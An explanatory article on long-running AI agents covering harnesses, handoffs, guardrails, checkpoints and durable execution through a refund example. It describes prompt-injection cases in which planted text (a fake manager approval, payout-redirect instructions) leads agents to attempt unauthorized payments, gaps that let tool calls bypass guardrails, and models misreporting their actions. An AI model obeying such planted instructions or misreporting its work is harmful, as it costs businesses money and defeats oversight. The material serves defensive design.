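# Long-running AI agents: durable state, human approval points and execution records

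## What a long-running agent is, and what can go wrong over a long task

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. It chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. A run is one complete execution of a task, including any pauses, crashes and restarts. Early agents mostly finished within minutes, but many now work for hours and some stay in service for weeks. Over such long periods, crashes and waits for someone's answer are routine, so the software has to be able to continue after them. Developers rely on three safeguards: durable state, which preserves a run when its process fails; approval points, where the run stops for a person's decision; and execution records, which show what happened.

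### The loop and the harness

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $500 coffee machine arrived broken. The program around the model builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model returns a tool call, which is a short structured request, to look up the order. The program runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests the delivery photos, and the loop continues until the model returns an ordinary reply with no tool call or reaches a limit on the number of turns. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes such a system, in which each specialist agent gets five to ten turns by default.

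The model itself stores nothing between calls. If the order number is missing from the next prompt, the model can't use it. The prompt also has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call, so on a long task someone or something must decide what to leave out.

The harness does that job. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code parses and runs tool calls, formats the results, assembles the prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. The harness has a large effect on results. In comparisons the paper cites, some coding harnesses processed up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others running the same model, and switching harnesses reversed the ranking of models.

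Some tool calls only read data. The agent can look up the coffee machine's order ten times without changing anything in the shop, using only time and computing. Other calls have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own program, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Repeating one of these calls can repeat the change, so a customer might be refunded ten times instead of once. Much of the difficulty with long runs comes from this difference, because the standard response to a software failure is to try again.

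### Where a run's information lives

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores that an agent reads and writes, and add a fifth for the harness alone. In the refund case they look like this:

| Place | What it holds | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The current prompt: instructions, tool descriptions, recent results | Gone, unless the harness can rebuild it |
| Session history | The full transcript of this run | Survives only if the harness wrote it to storage |
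| Persistent memory | Notes kept across runs, such as "this customer prefers email" | Survives, mistakes included |
| Outside environment | The order database, the customer's inbox, the payment service | Carries on regardless; money sent stays sent |
| Control data | Active approvals and the log of actions | Has to survive, out of the agent's reach |

Control data needs its own store because the agent could change an approval kept in its environment or memory. Session history is also unsuitable. When a harness rolls a run back to an earlier point, it removes the later part of that history, including any evidence recorded there.

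Information moves between these places all the time, and Shah and Kathrotia sort the failures into three kinds. First, unchecked content can get in. For example, the customer's email contains the line "your manager has already approved this", and the model treats it as true. Second, a rewrite can lose something, as when a summary of the conversation omits the instruction to refund only to the original card. Third, a restoration can be incomplete, as when the files go back to Monday's version but a note from Tuesday stays in memory.

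### How long agents now work

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, measured in human time, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

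An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and it has more than once exceeded what the available tests could measure reliably. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025, it doubled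 a little less than twice a year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The horizon is also a poor guide to how well models do work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

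Figures from real use are much lower. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents finished work from its own researchers without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed. Results also vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of those checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

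A model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks can fail more than half the time on an afternoon's work. This is mostly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear, automatically checkable success criteria, while a researcher's request depends on earlier conversations and a code base full of unwritten conventions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two horizons at 80% success. One is 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores, and the other is an internal OpenAI horizon 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The ratio deserves some suspicion because METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which is Naam's reconstruction. Still, horizons do seem to be shorter on real work, and OpenAI's data support this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had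 involved at least one human intervention.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and each step's outcome is independent of the others. The chance that all of *n* steps succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- 10 steps: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- 500 steps: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of having made no mistakes falls below 50% at step 69. To have a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each one.

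Steps in a long task don't succeed or fail independently, though assuming they do simplifies the calculation. An agent can notice some of its mistakes and repair them in later steps, for example by reading the error message from a failed test and fixing the code. If 1% of steps contain an error and the agent repairs four out of five errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps without lasting damage rises from 37% to 82%.

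Errors also carry forward, which makes success less likely. The 99% presumably describes a step that starts from correct information. Once a summary drops the instruction about the original card, the agent can perform every later step flawlessly and still pay the wrong account. If lost instructions and stale notes cut per-step reliability to 98% for the second half of the run, the 37% chance of success falls to 22%. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which researchers injected failures into systems of several agents. Faults spread further in longer chains of agents, and blind retries repeated the underlying error instead of fixing it.

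OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on which effect is stronger. If failures occurred independently and at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. Agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 21% on tasks about twice as long, but the observed rate was 35%. For March, the predicted rate was 5% and the observed rate was 13%. Repair could explain why agents did better than predicted, and so could researchers keeping the least promising long tasks for themselves.

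A third explanation is that some tasks are within an agent's ability and others are not. Repeated trials show this best. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three things that can vary when an agent repeats a task under identical conditions, namely whether it succeeds (outcome consistency), which actions it takes and in what order (trajectory consistency), and how much computing and money it uses (resource consistency). METR, which launches six runs of every task, has published results on outcome consistency. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon of the older GPT-5, an agent using that model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin flip, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

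Retrying therefore helps a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, and one success doesn't show which kind of task it was. A retry also can't undo damage outside the agent's own work. An agent that finds a bug in its draft can rewrite the draft, but if it has refunded the wrong person, it has to ask for the money back.

### A refund that takes three days

In the coffee machine example, the agent checks the order and the photos on Monday morning and concludes that the customer should get the $500. The shop requires a manager's approval for a refund of that size, and the manager is away until Thursday. On Tuesday night the server restarts and the agent's process stops. On Thursday the manager clicks "approve". The agent has perhaps two minutes of work to do, but the run lasts three days, and it should end with exactly one payment of $500 to the right card.

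Durable state is information about the run that the harness stores outside the running process, so that it survives the crash. Here it would include the finished checks, the proposed refund, the open request to the manager and the fact that no money has moved. Without it, the program would have no record of the question when the manager clicks on Thursday. Interruptions like Tuesday's are common. Over 23 days with a single agent and a single operator, Brady counted 714 language model timeouts, nearly 38 for each day of operation, and automatic restarts handled them without manual intervention. That system never overwrites a record; it works out its current state by replaying the stored operations in order. But the saved state can be out of date. If the process dies after the payment service accepts the refund but before the harness records the payment, the saved state will show the refund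 as unpaid, and a restart that follows it will pay the refund again.

An approval point is where the run stops until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Automatic checks, known as guardrails, can reject a refund larger than the order, but the shop wants a person to judge whether this customer should get $500. The harness has to enforce the stop because the model may not follow a prompt instruction to "ask the manager first", for example if it reads an email claiming that the manager has already agreed. The manager's approval should cover a single refund of a particular amount, for a particular order, to a particular card. The facts can also change in three days. For instance, the customer's bank may have already reversed the charge by Wednesday.

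An execution record is the stored account of what the agent read, what it did and what it was allowed to do. For the refund, it would contain the customer's email, the result of the order lookup, the proposed amount, the manager's identity and decision, and the payment service's confirmation, each with a time. The harness writes the record because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Running the agent again can't replace the record, because a second run may reach the same refund through different steps; *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that such variation complicates compliance audits. If the shop finds in March that it paid the customer twice, it can check the record to see whether the manager approved two refunds or the software used one approval twice, and therefore who is responsible for the second $500.

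## How frameworks run an agent: turns, handoffs and guardrails

Developers rarely need to write a harness from scratch. An orchestration framework, which is a software library or service, supplies one that calls the model, runs its tools and passes work from one agent to another. The framework's defaults determine, for example, how much of a conversation a second agent receives and whether any code checks the amount of a refund before the money is sent.

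### One refund in the OpenAI Agents SDK

Suppose the shop splits the coffee machine case between two agents. A triage agent reads incoming messages and looks up orders, and a refund agent can pay money back. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a component called the runner drives both of them. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes its loop in five steps, which look like this for the refund:

1. The runner calls the current agent's model, at first with the triage agent's instructions and tools.
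2. The runner inspects the model's output.
3. If the output contains tool calls, the runner executes them and returns to step 1. The triage agent gets the order details this way.
4. If the model has handed the task to another agent, the runner makes that agent the current one and returns to step 1, now with the refund agent's instructions and tools.
5. If the model has given a final answer and requested no more tool work, the runner returns the answer to the shop's application.

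Each pass through the loop is a turn. This refund might take five turns: the order lookup, the handoff, a check of the photos, the payment and the closing message to the customer.

The loop ends when the agent answers a message. If the customer writes back the next day, the application starts the runner again, and the model has the first exchange only if the conversation history is carried over. OpenAI lists four ways to do this. The application can keep the history and send it back each time, or it can use a session, an object that reads and writes the history in storage the developer chooses. The other two methods keep the history on OpenAI's servers, so the application sends only an identifier and the new message. OpenAI recommends choosing one method per conversation, because mixing them can duplicate messages in the prompt.

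A session lasts only as long as its storage. OpenAI's example uses a `MemorySession`, which keeps the conversation history in the program's own memory. That's fine for a demonstration, but Tuesday's server restart would have erased the history. A run that stops to wait for the manager also needs more than the history to resume, so the SDK returns a separate state object that the application can store.

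### LangGraph and the other frameworks

In LangGraph, an open-source framework from LangChain, the developer defines a graph. Each node is a function, and each edge determines which node runs next. All nodes read and write one shared state, a set of named fields such as `messages` or `order_id`. A node returns only its changes, and a rule for each field determines whether a new value replaces the old one or is added to a list. The simplest agent has two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs tools. If the model's reply contains tool calls, the graph runs the tool node and then returns to the model node; otherwise, the run ends. This is the same loop as OpenAI's, but the developer can rearrange its parts.

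For the refund, the developer could add a `refund_limit` field and an edge that sends any refund above that limit to a manager. The edge is ordinary code, so the model can't override it. The field stays in the state when work moves from the triage node to the refund node, but the refund agent's model receives it only if the node's code copies it into the prompt. LangGraph can save this state after each step, which makes restarts possible.

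Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, also uses graphs. Its nodes mainly send messages of fixed types along the edges, so a developer can see from the graph what each node receives. The framework has ready-made patterns for agents that work in sequence, in parallel or by handoff.

Google's Agent Development Kit arranges agents in a tree. A parent agent's model can transfer the conversation to a child agent. For fixed procedures, workflow agents run their child agents in order, in parallel or repeatedly, without using a model to choose what runs next.

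Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK provides the ready-made loop that runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists tools, permissions, cost limits and output as the things a developer controls. Each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns its final message to the main agent. OpenAI now has a comparable hosted product, the Agents API, which runs the harness of its coding agent Codex and shortens long contexts automatically. OpenAI recommends its Agents SDK to developers who want their own application to control storage and approvals.

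### What a handoff passes on

The model requests a handoff by calling a tool. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a handoff to an agent named "Refund Agent" appears in the model's tool list as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls it, the runner switches to that agent, which by default receives the entire conversation so far.

The developer can change this with an input filter, a function that takes the history and returns an edited version. According to OpenAI, the filter gets everything up to and including the handoff call, and can rewrite any of it. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. The developer can also require the model to supply data with the handoff, such as a reason for escalating a complaint, which the application can then log.

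After a handoff, the receiving agent controls the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends handoffs when a specialist should be responsible for the next response. Alternatively, the main agent can call the specialist as a tool, get a result back and stay responsible for the final answer. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction in another framework, where one tool delegates a subtask and collects the result, while a handoff lets the receiving agent continue directly with the user.

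A specialist called as a tool usually receives only what the main agent's model wrote in the request, but the main agent can check the result before replying. After a handoff, the specialist has the conversation, but the triage agent is no longer running and can't catch a mistake.

Suppose the shop's rule is that refunds over $200 need a manager. Whether the refund agent knows this depends on where the developer put the rule:

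- **In the triage agent's instructions.** The runner replaces these with the refund agent's instructions at the handoff, so the rule disappears even though the whole conversation passes across.
- **In the result of a policy lookup.** The rule passes across by default, but the filter that removes tool calls deletes it.
- **In a request to a specialist used as a tool.** The rule arrives only if the main agent's model thought to include it. "Refund $500, item arrived broken" is a perfectly reasonable request without it.
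- **In the code of the payment tool.** The rule applies whichever agent calls the tool and whatever that agent knows.

In the first three cases, the refund agent's input can describe a broken coffee machine and a $500 order, and include an instruction to refund damaged goods. The agent then pays $500. No component has malfunctioned and the decision was correct given the input, so an error monitor would not detect a problem.

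Rules that exist only as text seem to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that harnesses load into the prompt, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Shah and Kathrotia suggest checking at each delegation that the receiving agent's permissions are a subset of the sender's. This suits a main agent that lends out part of its own authority, but not the shop, where the triage agent hands customers over because it can't pay anyone and the refund agent can.

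### Which guardrails run, and when

The OpenAI SDK has three kinds of guardrail, and they cover less of a chain of agents than a developer might expect. OpenAI's *Guardrails* and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* give these rules:

| Guardrail | What it checks | When it runs | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message | Alongside the model by default; before it if the developer chooses blocking | Only the first agent in the chain |
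| Output | The final answer | After the agent has produced the answer | Only the agent that gives the final answer |
| Tool | The arguments or result of a tool call | Before or after the tool runs | Every agent that uses the guarded tool |

If an input or output guardrail finds a problem, the runner raises an error and stops. A tool guardrail can also stop the run this way, or it can skip the call and give the model a message such as "this refund needs a manager". The agent can then try something else.

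In the shop's chain, an input guardrail on the refund agent would never run, because the triage agent comes first. A developer worried about fraud might put one there because the refund agent has access to money. An output guardrail on the refund agent would run, but only on the closing message, after the payment. On a task that lasts hours, every side effect may have happened before an output guardrail starts.

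Tool guardrails avoid both problems because they are attached to the tool. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to whichever tool creates the side effect. However, tool guardrails apply only to tools that the developer defines as functions, not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. The handoff call also bypasses them, and OpenAI notes that an agent used as a tool has no direct setting for them. The shell is probably the worst omission, since a single command can delete a directory or send data to another server.

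### A payment that beats the check

The default for input guardrails is to run in parallel with the model, which saves time but creates a race. Suppose that the shop uses a single agent, that the customer's first message contains everything needed for a refund, and that a second model screens the message for fraud. Plausible timings would be:

| Time | Agent | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Model call starts | Check starts |
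| 1.2 s | Model requests a $500 refund | Still running |
| 1.7 s | Payment service sends the money | Still running |
| 3.0 s | Runner stops with an error | Check reports fraud |

The guardrail has worked as documented, but the shop has already refunded the $500. OpenAI says that in this mode the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. The application then receives an error indicating that the guardrail stopped the request. If the developer's code treats that error as proof that nothing happened, the shop may tell the customer that it refused the refund.

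The payment goes through before the check finishes whenever the model call and the tool together take less time than the check. With blocking turned on, the model call could not start until the check finished at 3.0 seconds, so the payment would never happen. Blocking delays each user message by three seconds, which matters in a live chat but is less than a tenth of a percent of the running time for an agent that works for an hour. There is little reason to use the parallel mode for a long-running agent that can spend money.

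Even a blocking input guardrail checks only the customer's message, so it can't catch the model later choosing the wrong card or entering $5,000 for the refund. A separate check has to examine the actual values in the refund call.

### What frameworks check before they run a tool

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether popular frameworks contain code that, once a model has requested a tool call, checks the specific argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. The audit covered specific versions of the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

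LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit all restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the values the model passes to those tools. LangGraph looks up the tool by name and runs it, usually after confirming that the arguments have the right form. LlamaIndex does much the same. The Stripe toolkit limits the types of action and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment. A correctly formatted account number therefore passes even if it belongs to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, which LangChain carried out against a simulated payment system.

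The audit's finding applies only to the frameworks' defaults. Developers can add human approval to LangChain, and anyone writing a LlamaIndex tool can include an approval step. Stripe's remote servers, which the audit didn't cover, may perform further checks. The audit also didn't cover the OpenAI SDK, whose tool guardrails are an obvious place for such a check, though the developer still has to write it.

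How much this matters depends on how often models request something they shouldn't. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted malicious instructions that presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, not successful theft. But a shop that handles thousands of refunds has good reason to choose a cheaper model, and the cheaper models attempted the harmful action more often on average.

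Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a short piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, the restricted arguments have approved values, the amount is under a ceiling and, where the policy requires one, the request carries an identifier that guards against repeats. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple "greater than" test doesn't catch. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but ten calls are too few to rule out a false refusal rate of up to about 26%.

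A $200 ceiling in ScopeGate would have stopped the $500 refund regardless of what information the handoff dropped. Approved values are harder to set, because the shop can't list every customer's card in advance. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design from November, instead records where each value came from and rejects a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, if the value appears only in untrusted content. It would reject a card number found only in the customer's email, but accept that number if it was in the shop's order record. Neither system can verify that the coffee machine was broken.

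### How faults spread between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied logs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The dropped refund limit involves all three, since the developer put the rule in the wrong place, one agent failed to pass it on and nothing checked the payment. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and its categories assume that agents share a process. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), when agents belong to different parties and keep private records, some of these failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur, and new ones appear.

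Logs show which failures happened but not what would have stopped them. For that, researchers inject faults on purpose. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the previous result. They injected five kinds of fault, with 30 runs each, and then repeated the experiment with the same calculation presented as a loan approval. The table gives the share of runs that still ended with the right answer:

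| Fault | Arithmetic | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong information enters the context | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The model recovered from visible failures much more easily than from wrong information that looked right, and retrying didn't help with the latter. The 100% figure may not apply to other tasks, however, because the model did the sum itself when the tool failed. A refund agent can't do the equivalent when the order database is down.

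Chen and colleagues also found that an error corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. This is weak evidence about real teams of agents because a single agent played every role and each stage had to use the previous stage's number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the spread was therefore built into the design.

A smaller test in the same paper is more useful for designing handoffs. When the model received a trusted copy of the earlier result and permission to correct errors, it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary setups. So telling the refund agent to "double-check everything" would probably achieve little unless it can also read the order and the refund limit from a source that the triage agent hasn't altered.

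Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three real multi-agent systems. They tested each system with both GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3, and measured the share of previously solved tasks that it could still solve. When critical information went missing, Camel, in which two agents talk in turn, still solved about 67%, while MetaGPT, in which all agents can read a shared pool of messages, solved over 90%. That favors the OpenAI default of passing on the whole conversation. But with faulty plans, MetaGPT fell as low as 44% because its agents work in a fixed sequence. Table-Critic, in which one agent reviews another's work and sends it back, stayed above 89%.

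Some of the difference may come from the tasks, though, because MetaGPT wrote code, Table-Critic answered questions about tables and Camel shopped on a simulated website. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested six systems on four types of task and also found that structure matters. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that could talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures.

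Review only helps if the reviewer is free to disagree. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's reviewing agent to trust the other agent's output unconditionally, then inserted errors into that output. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved before, because the reviewer often didn't follow the instruction. That fell to 6% with GPT-5, which did follow it. Developers can write such an instruction without meaning any harm. For example, they might tell a refund agent "The triage agent has already verified this order" as helpful context, and a model that follows instructions well may then skip its own check.

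## Saving a run and resuming it: checkpoints and event histories

To finish the refund on Thursday after Tuesday's restart, the harness needs a record of which steps are complete, what they returned and where to continue. Some frameworks save a snapshot of the whole state at intervals and restart from the latest one. Others keep a list of every completed step and rebuild the state from it.

### Snapshots in LangGraph

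LangGraph runs its nodes in rounds and saves a checkpoint after each round, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains. A graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input and one after each node. Each checkpoint also records which node to run next. To continue after a crash, the application calls the graph again with the run's thread ID and no new input.

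By default, every checkpoint contains the full value of every field. If a conversation grows by one message per round, the checkpoints from 100 rounds hold 5,050 messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 100). An option still in beta stores only the changes.

The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes to storage. In "exit" mode it writes only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person. In "async" mode it writes while the next step runs, and in "sync" mode it writes before the next step starts. The refund would survive Tuesday's restart even in "exit" mode, because LangGraph saved the run when it paused for the manager on Monday. In that mode, an agent that crashed after an hour of uninterrupted work would lose that hour's progress. The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes a weaker version of "sync", in which later steps can start before a save completes, so a crash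 can still lose recent checkpoints.

### Event histories in Temporal

Temporal is a workflow engine, meaning software that runs multi-step programs and restores them after failures. It divides a program into workflow code, which decides what happens next, and activities, which handle all interaction with the outside world. In an agent, the loop is workflow code, and each model or tool call is an activity. Temporal's service records in its own database when each activity starts and finishes, and what it returns.

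Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows how a run recovers when its worker, the process that executes the workflow code, dies in the middle of a task:

1. The service waits for the worker to respond. After a time limit, 10 seconds by default, it schedules the task again.
2. A worker fetches the event history and runs the workflow code from the top with the original input.
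3. Whenever the code requests an activity that has already finished, the worker supplies the stored result and doesn't run the activity again.
4. When the code requests something that isn't in the history, the worker runs it for real, and the run continues from there.

This is usually called durable execution. Mistral AI documents the same design for its workflows, and Temporal (2025) says OpenAI's Codex web agent and Replit's Agent 3 are built on its engine.

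### A crash after the second of three calls

Suppose that after Thursday's approval the agent has three calls left. It pays the $500, emails the customer and marks the order as refunded in the shop's database. The process dies just after the email. The outcome depends on how the developer divided the work:

| Setup | In storage at the crash | What runs after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, all three calls in one node | The state before the payment | Payment, email, order update |
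| LangGraph, one node per call | The state after the email | Order update |
| Temporal, all three calls in one activity | No result from the activity | Payment, email, order update |
| Temporal, one activity per call | Results of the payment and the email | Order update |

The customer receives $1,000 in the first and third cases. Restate, which sells a durable execution engine, uses a similar three-call tool in its critique of snapshots, *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026). Van Dongen objects that a checkpoint records the state at a boundary but not how far the code got afterwards. That's true, but developers can move the boundaries, and LangChain advises them to divide their code into tasks for this reason. Van Dongen also argues that when one of several parallel agents fails, the others often have to repeat finished work. But LangGraph stores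 each parallel node's output as soon as that node finishes, and LangChain promises that on resuming "you don't re-run the successful nodes".

The table applies only if the framework saved each result before the crash. If the payment result wasn't saved, both designs will repeat the payment unless the payment service recognizes an idempotency key, an identifier that marks the second request as a repeat.

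### Why replay needs deterministic code

Replay works only if the workflow code makes the same requests in the same order every time. Temporal illustrates this with a reporting program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay, it draws 14 and goes straight to the report. The history contains a timer at that point, so the request doesn't match and replay stops. By default, Temporal keeps retrying until a developer fixes the code.

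A language model seems to break this rule, since the same prompt can produce different replies. The solution is to run each call to the model as an activity. On Monday the model replied with a request to refund $500, and the history stored that reply. During Thursday's replay, the code receives the stored reply without calling the model, so it takes the same branch. Temporal gives the example of a travel agent that booked flights to Whistler and crashed before finding a hotel. The agent can use the stored decision to resume by looking for hotels in Whistler, whereas it might otherwise start again and book flights to Japan. Pydantic offers a wrapper that automatically turns an agent's model requests and tool calls into Temporal activities.

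Snapshots preserve model replies too, but only from nodes that finished. If a node calls the model, acts on the reply and crashes before the next snapshot, the restarted node calls the model again. The model might choose a card refund the first time and store credit the second, and the customer would get both. An idempotency key wouldn't help, because these are two different requests.

### Detecting the crash

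LangGraph is a library inside the application's process, so it stops when the process does. Van Dongen argues that this leaves the developer to detect the crash, find the run's ID and start it again. This is true of the library, but LangChain also offers an Agent Server that handles these steps. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*, each run records a heartbeat, a regular signal that its worker is alive. During a planned shutdown, the worker gives its runs a limited time to finish, then cancels them and returns them to a queue. The server retries a canceled run up to three times by default, starting from the last checkpoint.

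According to another forum reply, in *Deployment silently crashes*, searches for dead jobs run about every two minutes. A two-minute delay hardly matters to a refund that waits three days, though Van Dongen wants restarts within milliseconds. The critique makes a better point about retry counts, which are lost in a crash if the program keeps them in memory. LangChain's *Agent Server changelog* lists a change that moved the counts to a database.

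Automatic restarts aren't always desirable. By default, the Agno framework marks a crashed run as failed and lets an operator decide whether to try again. Developers can turn on automatic re-execution through Agno's Durable Queue, but the company recommends this only for runs that are safe to repeat or for which a possible repeat is better than waiting for the operator. For an agent that sends money, Agno's default seems right unless the developer has protected every payment against repetition.

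A run can also disappear completely if the process dies before the first checkpoint reaches storage. LangGraph then can't distinguish the lost run from one that never started. LangChain suggests that applications needing to know the difference record the request in their own database before calling the graph.

### Two processes on one run

A worker that misses a heartbeat may be slow or cut off from the network rather than dead, and it may carry on after the server has started a replacement. A customer who clicks "send" twice can also start two processes on the same run. Van Dongen warns of lost updates, corrupt state and duplicate side effects, and proposes numbering each attempt so that storage can reject writes from older attempts.

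Agno also discards late writes from a worker that its server has presumed dead. This protects the saved state, but it can't stop a payment that is already on its way. If the old worker sent the $500 before Agno discarded its write, the run's state doesn't show the payment.

LangChain's *Double texting* describes four ways to handle a second request that arrives during a run. The server can reject the new request, queue it, interrupt the first run to start the second, or roll back the first run and start again with the new request. All four are features of LangSmith Deployment, a LangChain product, and are not in the open-source library.

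### Code that changes during a three-day wait

Checkpoints don't record which version of the application produced them, and Van Dongen uses a change of scale to show what can go wrong as a result. Suppose the agent checks the customer with a fraud tool on Monday, and the tool returns 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most suspicious. On Wednesday the shop deploys a new version with a scale from 0 to 100. On Thursday the model reads the old "10" alongside the new tool description and concludes that the risk is low.

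According to LangChain's documentation, developers can safely reroute edges between existing nodes while a run is paused, but they can't rename or remove the node where it stopped, or add a required field that old checkpoints lack. These rules cover the structure of the graph and its state, so they wouldn't catch a change to the fraud score that keeps its type the same.

Replay is more sensitive to changes in the code. Temporal's *Versioning* warns that adding, removing or reordering the calls that a workflow waits for can make a running workflow fail to replay. In Temporal's example, an agent has paid for three research steps when someone deploys new code, and the run stops with an error. The error at least makes the problem visible. A change in the meaning of a tool's result, such as the new fraud scale, wouldn't trigger it because the sequence of calls stays the same.

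It is more reliable to pin each run to the code version it started on. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends this for AI agents that run for weeks, with upgrades at points where the run starts a fresh history. The shop then has to keep Monday's version running until Thursday, including any bugs that Wednesday's version fixed. Workflow names also matter when code changes. LlamaIndex Workflows can run on a replay engine called DBOS, which files each run under its workflow's name. By default that name comes from the code, so LlamaIndex warns that moving or renaming a class hides its unfinished runs from the new deployment.

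### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared what agent frameworks promise about resuming with what they actually do. The August paper defines six properties that a developer should be able to rely on:

| Property | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the state it had saved | The order and photo checks stay done |
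| Effect exactly-once | No side effect repeats unless someone asks for a new branch | The shop pays $500 once |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately answers one question twice to create two branches, each branch follows its own answer | The "refuse" branch doesn't pay |
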